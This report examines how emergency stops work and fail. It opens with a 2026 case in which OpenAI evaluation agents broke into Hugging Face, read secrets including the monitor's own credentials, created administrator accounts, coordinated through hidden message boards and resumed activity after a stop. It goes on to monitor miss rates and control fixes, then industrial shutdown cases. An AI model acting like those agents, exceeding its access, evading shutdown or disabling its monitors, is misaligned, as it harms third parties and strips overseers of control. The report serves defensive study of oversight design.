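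Hugging Face was the first to stop the agents and keep them out, at least on its own systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model helped to sort security signals from everyday noise and flagged the intrusion. The company then closed the flaw that had let the agents in, revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said security leaders should know whether they can spot an AI in their network and shut it down fast (Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026)). Hugging Face could do both, but only after the agents had been in its systems for a weekend.

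The victim's stop could not end the activity at its source. After July 13, the agents turned back to OpenAI's networks and continued their activity for six days. There was also no single session to close. Perez cites an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, which found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

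Identifying whose agents they were took longer than stopping them. OpenAI made the connection a week after the intrusion ended, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it and one day after OpenAI's own alert. On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face only as a customer worried about its data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident.

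Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack records with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights that it could run on its own machines, and reconstructed more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. Anyone planning to use AI in an emergency should check beforehand whether the model's safeguards would block the evidence.

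### The stops that came too late

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. The June 27 alert led responders to the right evaluation. They could have ended it, but on-call staff advised that this was not required. The weak point was that decision, since detection had worked well enough. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

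On July 5, responders took the affected server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and tightened access. Evaluations resumed two days later, and agents were back on the internet by 00:06 on July 8. The repairs closed one route and, as a side effect, erased the agents' message board. Agents then built another board, and some of them used a model that had trained while the first one was available. Clearing the server did not change any habits that training may have reinforced in the model's weights. The leaders handling the July 5 response did not know about the message board or what it meant, although another team had noticed it in May.

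OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of the agents' activity to their persistence on evaluation tasks that seemed impossible. Their behavior can be explained without assuming that they wanted to avoid shutdown. An agent that keeps trying to finish its task will look for a new account after losing the old one, which can defeat a stop as thoroughly as deliberate resistance would.

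On July 19, responders made the first stops five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. This was a step toward a common-cause failure, because agents that could disable the tool would remove both the warning and a means of checking whether the stop had worked. An administrator account that an agent created that afternoon remained until responders deleted it at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they began ending the runs.

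The cleanup was much larger than the stop itself. Within hours, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents were using to exchange messages. OpenAI also locked down the weights of the main model and related models, but it overlooked one version for six days, until July 29, perhaps because that version had seen little use. A shutdown of "the model" assumes that the developer has a complete inventory of its models, which OpenAI did not have during this emergency.

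### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company paused research runs that could execute code or use internet tools, then cleared them one by one. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety. The incident was one reason for the pause. Another was OpenAI's conclusion that an unreleased model called Astra, which it says took no part in the attack, presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under the company's own rules.

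Monitors now examine a model's written reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI aims to notify people within 30 minutes after the monitoring surfaces something concerning. Under the 30-minute rule, the best-known change, staff must then either establish that the alert is false or pause the activity within another 30 minutes. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, an agent can keep running for an hour after the monitoring flags it.

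On July 19, the agents began reading the secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so even a pause an hour after the alert would have come first. The rule might have mattered more on June 27, when staff judged that they did not need to stop an evaluation they knew was behaving unexpectedly. Under the new rule, an alert serious enough to page them would have required a pause unless they could show the alert was false.

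OpenAI is also working on a system that will end evaluations automatically if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. This would help when a responder is absent or asleep, but not when one reads the alert and wrongly dismisses it. The company is developing another tool that will let responders halt every evaluation of a given type, or every run of a given agent, across the company, so that they do not have to close hundreds of sessions individually.

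OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But during its investigation, OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to train its monitors to recognize that kind of behavior better, so they may do worse on a new kind. By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers of monitoring ahead of the human response.

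Anthropic tested one such monitor by running 40 simulated attacks past it ten times each, and described the tests in a report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model. Axios reports that the monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. An automatic stop that relied on the same monitor would also have missed those 20.

### What stock exchanges learned from runaway programs

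Stock trading software can lose money faster than people can work out what is wrong. In late July 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest US stock trading firms, installed new code on only seven of the eight computers that sent its orders to market. The eighth still had an old, unused function, and on the morning of August 1 the new setup accidentally switched it on. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, the system made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million.

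Knight had warnings and limits in place, but none of them could stop the trading. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff did not usually read them. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to any automatic control. It also had no written procedure for such an emergency. Its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven computers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those as well.

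The attempted stop failed and made things worse because people tried to repair the program before halting it. A 30-minute rule would not have saved Knight either, since the firm could have lost about $300 million by the deadline. After the orders stopped, Knight still held billions of dollars' worth of shares it had never meant to buy, along with large bets against other shares, and it took much of its loss getting out of those positions.

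A US rule already required brokers to block orders that exceeded preset financial limits, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under that rule. European rules that took effect in 2018 go further. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately, at every exchange it uses, and must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Exchanges must also have their own kill function, which they can use when a firm is technically unable to cancel its orders. The exchange's kill function has a different operator and runs on different computers from the firm's, but neither one reverses a completed trade.

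Exchanges also have stops that apply to everyone. US stock trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, unless it is already late in the day. At 20%, trading ends for the day. These halts took effect four times in March 2020. Nobody has to judge who caused the fall or whether it makes sense, and traders know the thresholds in advance. But the halts block sound trades as well as mistaken ones, and they would not have stopped Knight, whose errors distorted individual stocks without moving the whole market that far.

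AI developers can copy some of this fairly easily. They can set limits on an agent's spending, deletions or new accounts, enforce them outside the model, and have the agent stop when it reaches one. A limit of 50 deletions, for example, would have saved most of Yue's email without anyone having to decide whether the agent was misbehaving. The exchange's kill function is harder to copy. Every order for a listed stock must go through a trading venue that can refuse it, whereas an AI agent may use hundreds of unrelated services, and no single institution can block its access to all of them. There is also no agreed number, comparable to a 7% fall in an index, at which everyone's agents should stop.

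## Emergency stops and interlocks on machines, robots and vehicles

The emergency stop on a factory machine works even when the machine's control program fails. Pressing the red button typically interrupts the current that holds the motor's power contacts closed, and springs then pull them open. An interlock is a physical or electrical device that automatically prevents a dangerous action unless a condition is met, like the switch that keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open.

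### Inside an emergency-stop circuit

Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, a handbook from the German accident insurers' research institute, describe a typical circuit for stopping a motor. Current reaches the motor through two contactors, one after the other. A contactor is a switch that stays closed only while current flows through its coil. The stop works in this order:

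1. Someone presses the button, which forces two separate contacts apart.
2. A safety relay, a control unit that handles only safety functions, monitors each contact through its own wiring. If either contact opens, the relay cuts the current to both coils.
3. Springs open the contactors. Either one alone disconnects the motor.
4. If the machine could coast or drop a load, a brake engages. In many such brakes, electricity holds a spring back, so losing power applies the brake.
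5. The button stays down until someone releases it by hand. The machine still does not move until someone gives a separate start command.

A broken wire has the same effect as pressing the button, so the circuit is fail-closed. A contactor whose contacts have welded together is more dangerous, because the fault is hidden until the contactor has to open. Each contactor therefore has a second set of contacts, mechanically linked to the first, that signals to the relay whether the contactor has opened. If one contactor sticks closed, the other can still stop the motor, and the relay blocks the next start.

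In the handbook's example, operators start the machine about twice a month, and each start tests the contactors. Only pressing the button tests the button itself, so operators must press it at least once a year. Hauke and colleagues calculate that the circuit fails dangerously 8.8 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, or about once in 1,300 years. The calculation leaves out the chance that nobody presses the button.

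Another of their circuits contains a small escalation ladder. If its main contactor fails to open, a monitoring device trips an upstream circuit breaker. Designers have to allow for the extra time this takes, and maintenance staff have to test the breaker by hand because the machine rarely uses it.

### Three ways to remove power

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop:

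| Category | What happens | When it is suitable | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | The machine halts quickly without power, or has a brake | It coasts, falls or drops its load |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to rest, and then the power goes off | The motors can halt it faster or more safely than friction can | The fault may be in the electronics that do the braking |
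| 2 | The motors bring the machine to rest, and the power stays on | A pause in normal work | A fault could set it moving again |

According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, categories 0 and 1 are suitable for emergencies and category 2 is not. Neither category 0 nor category 1 is always safer. A heavy saw blade might coast for a minute after a category 0 stop but halt in five seconds if its motor brakes it. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of a machine's working area while it coasts. When a robot arm makes a category 0 stop, each joint may brake as fast as it can, so the arm can leave its programmed path and hit something nearby.

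A time limit reduces the risk of a category 1 stop. ABB's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for one of its robot controllers, describes a controller that brakes the arm with its motors and cuts the power after about one second. A faulty drive could therefore keep the arm moving only briefly.

Operating systems often allow a similar delay before a forced kill so that a well-behaved program can save its work, but a hostile AI agent could use those seconds to start a copy of itself elsewhere. Responders who suspect resistance should go straight to the forced kill and accept some lost work.

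### What ISO 13850 requires

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known as ISO 13850, contains the general rules for emergency stops. A single human action must trigger the stop. The stop must override every other function in every operating mode, without disabling protections such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. It must hold until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine.

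The standard also requires that nobody have to consider the consequences before pressing the button. Designers must therefore decide in advance how fast the machine slows down, in what order its parts stop and which parts keep their power. A magnetic chuck, for example, grips a workpiece with a magnet. If the emergency stop switched off the magnet while the workpiece was spinning, the workpiece could fly off.

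The standard does not apply to machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. It also forbids designers from using the button as a substitute for guards and other safeguards.

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings them to a safe state. But Perez points out that such laws rarely specify what counts as a safe state or who may stop the system.

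Many AI agents would not meet the machinery standard. Cloud software often restarts any process that ends unexpectedly, so an agent can be running again seconds after someone kills it. A developer also may not know which hospitals or companies depend on a model, so the person deciding whether to stop it has to weigh the consequences during the emergency.

### Therac-25: replacing interlocks with software

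The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government records.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment required an electron beam about 100 times as strong. The beam struck a metal target to produce X-rays, and a filter then absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could kill the patient.

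The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had helped build two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20. Both were older machines with a computer added for convenience, and they kept their hardware interlocks. On the Therac-20, independent circuits prevented the beam from turning on in a dangerous configuration. AECL left many of these protections out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the turntable. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and gave, without justification, a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy.

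In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed a correction made in that time. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of radiation dose) in less than a second, instead of the intended 180.

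The machine stopped itself only after 0.3 seconds, because it waited for three high readings in a row. The radiation had also overwhelmed its detectors, so the screen showed too small a dose. The operator was used to harmless pauses and pressed the key to continue. The patient died five months later. In April, the same error at the same clinic killed another man.

The Therac-20 had the same programming error but also had a hardware interlock, which allows an unusually direct comparison with the machine that lacked one. At the University of Chicago, a physicist noticed that the Therac-20's fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using it, because the students corrected their entries in unusual ways. The error was only a nuisance there, because the hardware prevented the beam from turning on.

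AECL at first tried to fix individual faults. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, it blamed a small switch and said its fix had reduced the hazard at least 100,000-fold. A consultant recommended an independent sensor for the turntable, but AECL did not install one. After the Tyler accidents, the company told clinics to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and use tape to disable the switch underneath.

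The next accident, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, came from a different error. A counter in the software returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped the turntable check when the counter was zero. The operator pressed a button at exactly that moment. A patient who should have received 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000, and died in April.

The US Food and Drug Administration then told AECL to recommend that clinics stop routine treatments, and required a hardware interlock on the turntable. The final plan of July 1987 also included a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, without relying on the software. Any dose error would require a full reset. The operator had to hold down a foot switch, a dead-man's control, for some movements of the machine.

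The turntable interlock and the pulse circuit protect against errors that nobody has found yet, which is useful for AI because developers cannot list everything a model might do. If an agent controls a drug pump, a mechanical limit on the flow works whatever the agent requests. But Leveson's retrospective *The Therac-25*, written thirty years after the accidents, notes that software often controls the remaining hardware backups, so an agent might be able to disable those too.

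### Ethiopian Airlines 302: a stop that came too late

On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed about six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused a program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

Pilots normally adjust, or trim, the stabilizer with electric switches on their control columns. Two cutout switches beside the throttles disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabilizer. After that, the pilots have to move the stabilizer with a hand-operated wheel.

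The sequence below comes from the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary and final reports. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* summarizes the final report's cockpit transcript, and AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* covers the earlier flight data. Trim was 5.6 units at takeoff, and lower numbers mean the stabilizer pushes the nose further down.

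| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS moves the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 units; the pilots bring it back to 2.4 |
| 05:40:20 | MCAS moves it to 0.4; the pilots bring it back to 2.3 |
| 05:40:37 | The pilots switch off the electric trim |
| 05:40:41 | MCAS commands more nose-down trim, but the stabilizer does not respond |
| 05:41:09 | The pilots start straining to turn the wheel, without success |
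| 05:41:46 | The captain asks whether the trim works; the first officer says it does not |
| 05:43:11 | Two brief electric commands move the stabilizer from 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 05:43:20 | MCAS moves it to 1.0, and the aircraft dives |

The cutout worked, since the next MCAS command did not move the stabilizer. But it left the stabilizer in a dangerous position and disconnected the easiest means of correcting it. The force of the air on the stabilizer rises with the square of the speed, and the engines were still near takeoff power. Pulling back on the control columns to keep the nose up also made the manual trim wheel harder to turn. The stabilizer's response at 05:43:11 shows that the electric trim was on again, presumably because the pilots had restored it as a last resort. Restoring the electric trim also let MCAS move the stabilizer again.

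Investigators disagreed about how much the crew could have done. The final report blamed Boeing for failing to give pilots procedures for dealing with MCAS. According to AIN (2022), the US National Transportation Safety Board replied that the pilots could have kept the forces on their control columns manageable, even after the cutout, by using more electric nose-up trim. The board wanted the report to examine why they had not. The two positions are compatible, because the right order was to correct the trim before cutting the power, but the crew had to work this out while responding to many warnings.

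A switch that disabled only the automatic commands might have helped on the 737 MAX. The previous generation of the 737 had such a cutout switch, which left the pilots' electric trim working. On the MAX, either cutout switch disabled the pilots' electric trim as well as the automatic commands, *The Seattle Times* reported in 2019.

People stopping an AI agent could make a similar mistake by revoking every credential on a company's account, which may lock them out of the tools they need to cancel the agent's pending payments. The stop plan should therefore specify what to reverse first and which controls must keep working afterward.

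### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its motors, so cutting their power makes it fall. If a 65-kilogram robot falls and its center of mass drops 0.8 meters, it releases about as much energy as a 20-kilogram sack falling 2.6 meters. A worker who pressed the emergency stop because the robot was too close could end up underneath it.

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots (revised in 2025), covers robot arms, including those on mobile platforms. Its emergency stops end with the motors unpowered, which is usually safe for an arm with brakes but not for a robot standing on two legs. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. In 2025, a study group on humanoid robots at the IEEE, an engineering association, also identified stability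 as an area that needs new standards.

If a legged robot sat or knelt before its power went off, a category 0 stop would become a category 1 stop. Boston Dynamics offers both kinds on Spot, its four-legged robot, which can cut motor power immediately or settle on the ground first. Spot also stops by itself if the program responsible for the stop fails to keep checking in, which makes this a dead-man's control.

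The gentler stop, in which the robot sits down, needs working legs, sensors and software, and a fault in any of these may be why someone pressed the button. A designer could set a time limit on sitting down and keep people far enough away that the robot would not hit them if it fell. Neither measure would help much if the robot were carrying a patient.

### Driverless cars that stop in the road

A driverless car that stops when it is uncertain may avoid a collision but block an ambulance. On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections around the city and added to the congestion. The company suspended service and resumed it the next day.

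Three days after the outage, Waymo wrote that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in traffic for an answer. If the staff can answer 80 requests a minute and 200 cars send requests at the same time, the last car waits two and a half minutes.

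Each car's request was reasonable on its own, but the outage made many cars send requests at the same time, so a precaution that worked for one car failed for the fleet. Waymo eventually instructed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in groups. This sequenced shutdown required the cars to keep driving for a while.

Pulling over can also be the wrong response. In October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but its software misjudged the collision, so it tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Staying where it was would have blocked the street but spared her some of her injuries.

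California has begun to give public officials some control over stopping and moving driverless cars. Since July 2026, state law has required driverless car companies to maintain an emergency phone line to a remote operator who can immobilize a car or have it moved. Emergency officials can also send a company a message marking an area that its cars must leave or avoid, and the company then has two minutes to instruct its fleet. The deadline applies to the company's instruction, so a car stuck in traffic may remain in the area long afterward.

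## Shutdown systems in chemical plants, reactors and oil wells

Cutting the power stops most factory machines within about a minute. In a chemical plant or nuclear reactor, heat and pressure can keep building after the power is cut, so shutting down in the wrong order can release hazardous material.

In some chemical reactors, two liquids react and give off heat while a pump circulates cooling water around the vessel. Cutting all power stops the pump and the stirrer but not the reaction. If the vessel then warms by 1.5°C a minute at first, and the reaction, like many others, doubles in speed with every 10°C, the first 10 degrees take almost five minutes, the next 10 about two and a half, and each further 10 half as long as the 10 before. Unless the ingredients run out, the temperature climbs out of control within ten minutes and the pressure may burst the vessel. A safer shutdown closes the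 feed first and keeps the cooling and stirring going until the reaction has died down.

Reactors have a slower version of this problem. Just after the chain reaction ends, radioactive material in the fuel still produces about 6% of the reactor's full heat, which falls to about 1% after a few hours. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the three operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for their cooling, and all three cores melted.

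### The layers of a chemical plant

Perez describes how each of a plant's protective layers covers failures that the others may miss. The pressures below are invented examples for a vessel that normally runs at 10 bar.

| Pressure | Layer | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bar | Process control | A computer adjusts the cooling to keep the pressure steady | A fault in this computer may have started the trouble |
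| 12 bar | Operator response | An alarm sounds, and an operator reduces the feed | The alarm is broken, or the operator has too little time |
| 14 bar | Safety instrumented system | A separate controller closes the feed valve | A sensor misreads, or the valve sticks |
| 16 bar | Relief device | The pressure itself pushes open a spring-loaded valve | The valve is blocked or too small |
| After a release | Containment | Walls or a second tank hold what escapes | More escapes than they can hold |

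If the pressure rises by half a bar a minute, the operator has four minutes between the alarm and the automatic shutdown. At five times that rate, the operator has 48 seconds, and the alarm adds very little protection.

A safety instrumented system has three parts: a sensor, a logic unit that compares the reading with a limit, and a device that acts, usually a valve. In a common arrangement, compressed air holds the feed valve open against a spring. When the reading passes the limit, the logic unit cuts an electrical signal, the air escapes and the spring closes the valve. Losing the air supply or the electricity has the same effect, so the system is fail-closed.

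The sensor, logic unit and valve must all work, so their chances of failure add up, whereas the chances for independent layers multiply. If the sensor fails one time in 500, the logic unit one in 2,000 and the valve one in 100, the system fails about one time in 80. A perfect logic unit would improve that only to about one in 83. Likewise, improving an AI monitor helps little if the method it relies on to stop agents is unreliable.

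A relief valve needs no electricity or software, but its discharge has to go somewhere safe. In 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a unit during startup, and the liquid went through the relief system into a drum that overflowed. The resulting explosion killed 15 people.

The drum's high-level alarm never sounded. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), a report mainly about a later accident, explains why regular tests had not revealed the fault. Every six months, technicians pushed the alarm's float up with a metal rod, and the alarm worked. Pushing the float by hand hid a defect that probably kept it from responding properly to liquid. The technicians did not follow the manufacturer's test procedure, which was to raise the liquid level.

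### Two failed trips at Salem

In a pressurized water reactor, electromagnetic mechanisms hold the control rods out of the core. Cutting power to these mechanisms drops the rods into the core, where they absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Engineers call this a reactor trip, or scram. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, the power ran through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one would trip the reactor.

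Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The undervoltage attachment had a coil that held back a latch while current flowed. When the current stopped, the latch was supposed to release a lever that lifted the breaker's trip bar. The shunt trip had a coil that opened the breaker when current flowed through it. The automatic protection system acted only on the undervoltage attachments, while the operators' trip handle acted on both devices.

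On February 22, 1983, Salem's Unit 1 was starting up at 20% power when the water level in its steam generators fell. The protection system sent a valid trip signal, but neither breaker opened. Operators had seen the level falling and tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. Nobody noticed that the automatic trip had failed, and operators restarted the reactor.

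Three days later, at 12% power, the same thing happened, and operators tripped the reactor after 25 seconds (30 according to an NRC rulemaking paper). Questions from NRC inspectors led the plant to recheck the computer printout from February 22, and it discovered the first failure. The quick manual trip that day had protected the reactor but also hidden the failure of the automatic trip.

The coils had lost their current as intended, but the latches stuck. *Salem Restart Status Report* (Dircks, 1983) lists dirt, wear and a lack of lubrication among the likely contributors. The plant had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since their installation. After a breaker failed on Unit 2 in January 1983, technicians cleaned and lubricated the attachments on Unit 1 but did not follow the manufacturer's latest instructions. The work orders classified the job as unrelated to safety, so it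 received no quality review. Both breakers had the same design and the same poor maintenance, which made a common-cause failure likely.

The attachments also had little force to spare. The manufacturer rejected any breaker whose trip bar needed more than 31 ounces of force to lift, but investigators found one at Salem that needed 38. Friction in a worn attachment reduced the force it could apply. NRC staff wanted the plant to show that each attachment could apply at least twice the force its breaker required.

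The undervoltage attachment was in theory the better design, because it tripped the breaker if it lost power. The shunt trip needed power to work, and the plant's safety analysis did not rely on it. But the shunt trip opened the breakers on both days, because it did not depend on the stuck latches.

The plant had tested the breakers every week through the shunt trip, but it tested each undervoltage attachment only once every two months. The weekly tests therefore revealed little about the automatic route, and they may have damaged it, since vibration from repeated use could have nicked the latches. More frequent testing makes a stop more reliable only if the tests don't wear it out. The NRC had the plant reduce the shunt tests to once a month.

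An AI developer could make a similar mistake by running drills with a manual shutdown command, but having its monitor stop agents through different code. The drills would not test whether the automatic stop works.

No damage occurred at Salem, and operators acted well within the time available. The NRC still estimated that each event, in which both breakers failed to respond automatically, had about a 0.2% chance of leading to core damage. This estimate assumed that operators would fail to trip the reactor by hand one time in ten, and it did not account for the low power level.

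### The 1984 rule

As a first remedy, the NRC asked plants with Westinghouse reactors, like Salem, and those with Babcock & Wilcox reactors to connect the automatic trip signal to their existing shunt trips as well.

NRC staff also wanted backups that did not depend on the same breakers. Minogue (1983), in *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram*, forwarded a paper in which staff argued that existing trip systems were well protected against random faults but not against common-cause failures. Each reactor then needed to trip about ten times a year. At that rate, a system that failed once in 10,000 attempts would fail about once in 1,000 years at one reactor, but about once a decade across 100 reactors. The staff estimated that new equipment would cost $3.5 million to $5.5 million per plant.

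The NRC adopted its rule in June 1984, and it remains in force in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*. An anticipated transient is a disturbance that operators expect to happen from time to time, such as a loss of the water that feeds the steam generators. The requirements depend on the type of reactor:

| Reactor | Backup for stopping the chain reaction | Other required backup |
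|---|---|---|
| Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox pressurized water reactor | A second trip system, different from the first and independent of it | Automatic start of emergency feedwater and shutdown of the turbine |
| Westinghouse pressurized water reactor | None | The same |
| Boiling water reactor | A second way to insert the rods, and pumps that inject boron, which absorbs neutrons | Automatic shutdown of the pumps that circulate water through the core |

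The second trip system must be separate all the way from the sensor's output to the point where it cuts power to the control rods. Westinghouse reactors are not required to have one. The staff had proposed including them, and the accident that hastened the rule happened at one. The backups they are required to have limit the damage from a failed trip but do not stop the chain reaction.

Critics doubted that more equipment would solve the problem. At an advisory meeting in June 1983, according to NRC minutes, W. Kerr noted that poor maintenance and management had caused the failure and asked, "How does this fix match the problem?" The NRC's *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* contains evidence for Kerr's view. When the NRC followed up at 50 facilities, only two sites besides Salem reported malfunctions of the undervoltage attachment. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without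 Scram* calls the rule "too little, too late" because other measures had already reduced the hazard.

Diversity can help even when maintenance is poor, although a poorly run plant could neglect two different systems. The shunt trip was in the same neglected breakers as the undervoltage attachment and still worked. Diversity also doesn't require anyone to guess which part the staff will neglect.

### The reactor's own escalation ladder

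Before the failures, Salem's operators generally checked whether the automatic trip had worked before using the trip handle. Afterward, the NRC required them to trip the reactor by hand as soon as the indicators showed that the protection system had signaled a trip, without first assessing the condition of the whole plant. Staff accepted that this would occasionally stop the reactor unnecessarily.

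If the first trip handle failed, Dircks reports, the revised procedure told operators to continue through these steps until the reactor tripped:

1. Turn the second trip handle.
2. Press the buttons that open the individual breakers.
3. Shut down the turbine by hand.
4. Cut the power supply to the machines that feed electricity to the control rods.
5. Start safety injection, which pumps water containing boron into the reactor.
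6. Trip the reactor and turbine from outside the control room.

The first two steps can fail if the breakers are jammed. The fourth avoids those breakers by cutting the power further upstream, and the fifth can work even if the rods are stuck. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in June 1980, about 40% of one reactor's rods failed to insert fully because water had collected in the pipes of the system that moves them, so opening a different breaker would not have helped.

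Shutting down the turbine does not directly stop the chain reaction, and at least one Salem operator questioned doing it before confirming the trip, because the turbine helps carry heat away. NRC staff considered the worst case, in which the reactor loses its feedwater and does not trip. If the turbine stopped within about a minute and a half, the pressure would stay within design limits even with the reactor still running, partly because the steam generators would keep more of their water. An operator could hardly work that out during the emergency, so the order of the steps has to be decided and explained to operators in advance.

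The first five steps use controls on the main board in the control room, so operators can complete them quickly. Sending someone to a breaker elsewhere in the plant takes longer, but it bypasses any faults in the control room's switches and wiring.

### The blowout preventer at Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 people. The cement at the bottom of the well had failed, and the crew had misread a test of it. The remaining barrier was the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the seafloor.

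The blowout preventer's valves closed the well in different ways. An annular preventer squeezed a rubber ring around the drill pipe, and pipe rams closed around the pipe from both sides. The blind shear ram had blades to cut through the pipe and seal the well completely. The crew could trigger the shear ram with an emergency disconnect button, which would also release the rig from the well. If the rig lost contact with the blowout preventer, a dead-man system was supposed to close the shear ram automatically.

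The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reconstructed the sequence from pressure records, a computer simulation and tests of the recovered equipment:

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:51 | Oil and gas begin to enter the well |
| 9:09 | The flow is strong enough for the rig's instruments to show it clearly |
| 9:43 | The crew closes an annular preventer, but it leaks |
| 9:47 | The crew closes at least one pipe ram, which seals the well around the pipe |
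| 9:49 | The first explosions occur |
| Soon after | The dead-man system probably closes the shear ram partway, and oil flows again |
| 9:52–9:56 | A crew member presses the emergency disconnect button, with no sign of any effect |

The crew used its first stop 52 minutes after the flow began. By then, fast-moving fluid had probably worn away the rubber in the annular preventer. A blowout preventer works best when it is activated before a blowout starts. The board considers it hard to get the failure rate below one in 100 when a system relies on people to detect the danger and respond.

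The disconnect button needed a working connection to the seafloor, which the explosions had probably destroyed. The dead-man system was meant for this situation. It would act once the preventer had lost power and communication from the rig, communication between its two control units, and hydraulic pressure from the rig. But it was only partly fail-closed, because it needed charged batteries and stored hydraulic pressure to move the ram. A spring-loaded valve needs no battery because its spring stores the energy to move it.

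The two control units, called the blue and yellow pods, were supposed to back each other up. Bad wiring in the blue pod made it behave as if it had already lost contact with the rig. It probably kept checking for the remaining condition until its main battery ran down, some time before the accident.

The yellow pod had a different wiring fault. Either of two coils could open a valve that controlled the shear ram, but someone had wired them to work against each other, so the valve would normally have stayed shut with both switched on. A smaller battery in the pod had probably also failed, which left one coil without a command and let the other open the valve. If the board is right, the dead-man system worked that night only because that battery had failed.

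The shear ram still did not seal the well, because the drill pipe had bent and part of it lay outside the blades. According to the board, closing the pipe ram had trapped high pressure inside the pipe while the pressure around it, above the ram, was much lower. No pipe is perfectly straight, and one wall of a slightly curved pipe has a larger area for the pressure to push on, so a large enough pressure difference bends the pipe further. Closing the pipe ram sealed the well at 9:47, but it probably also caused the shear ram to fail. The shear ram then punctured the pipe and let the oil flow again. The well might not have stayed sealed anyway, since the pipe still led up to a burning rig.

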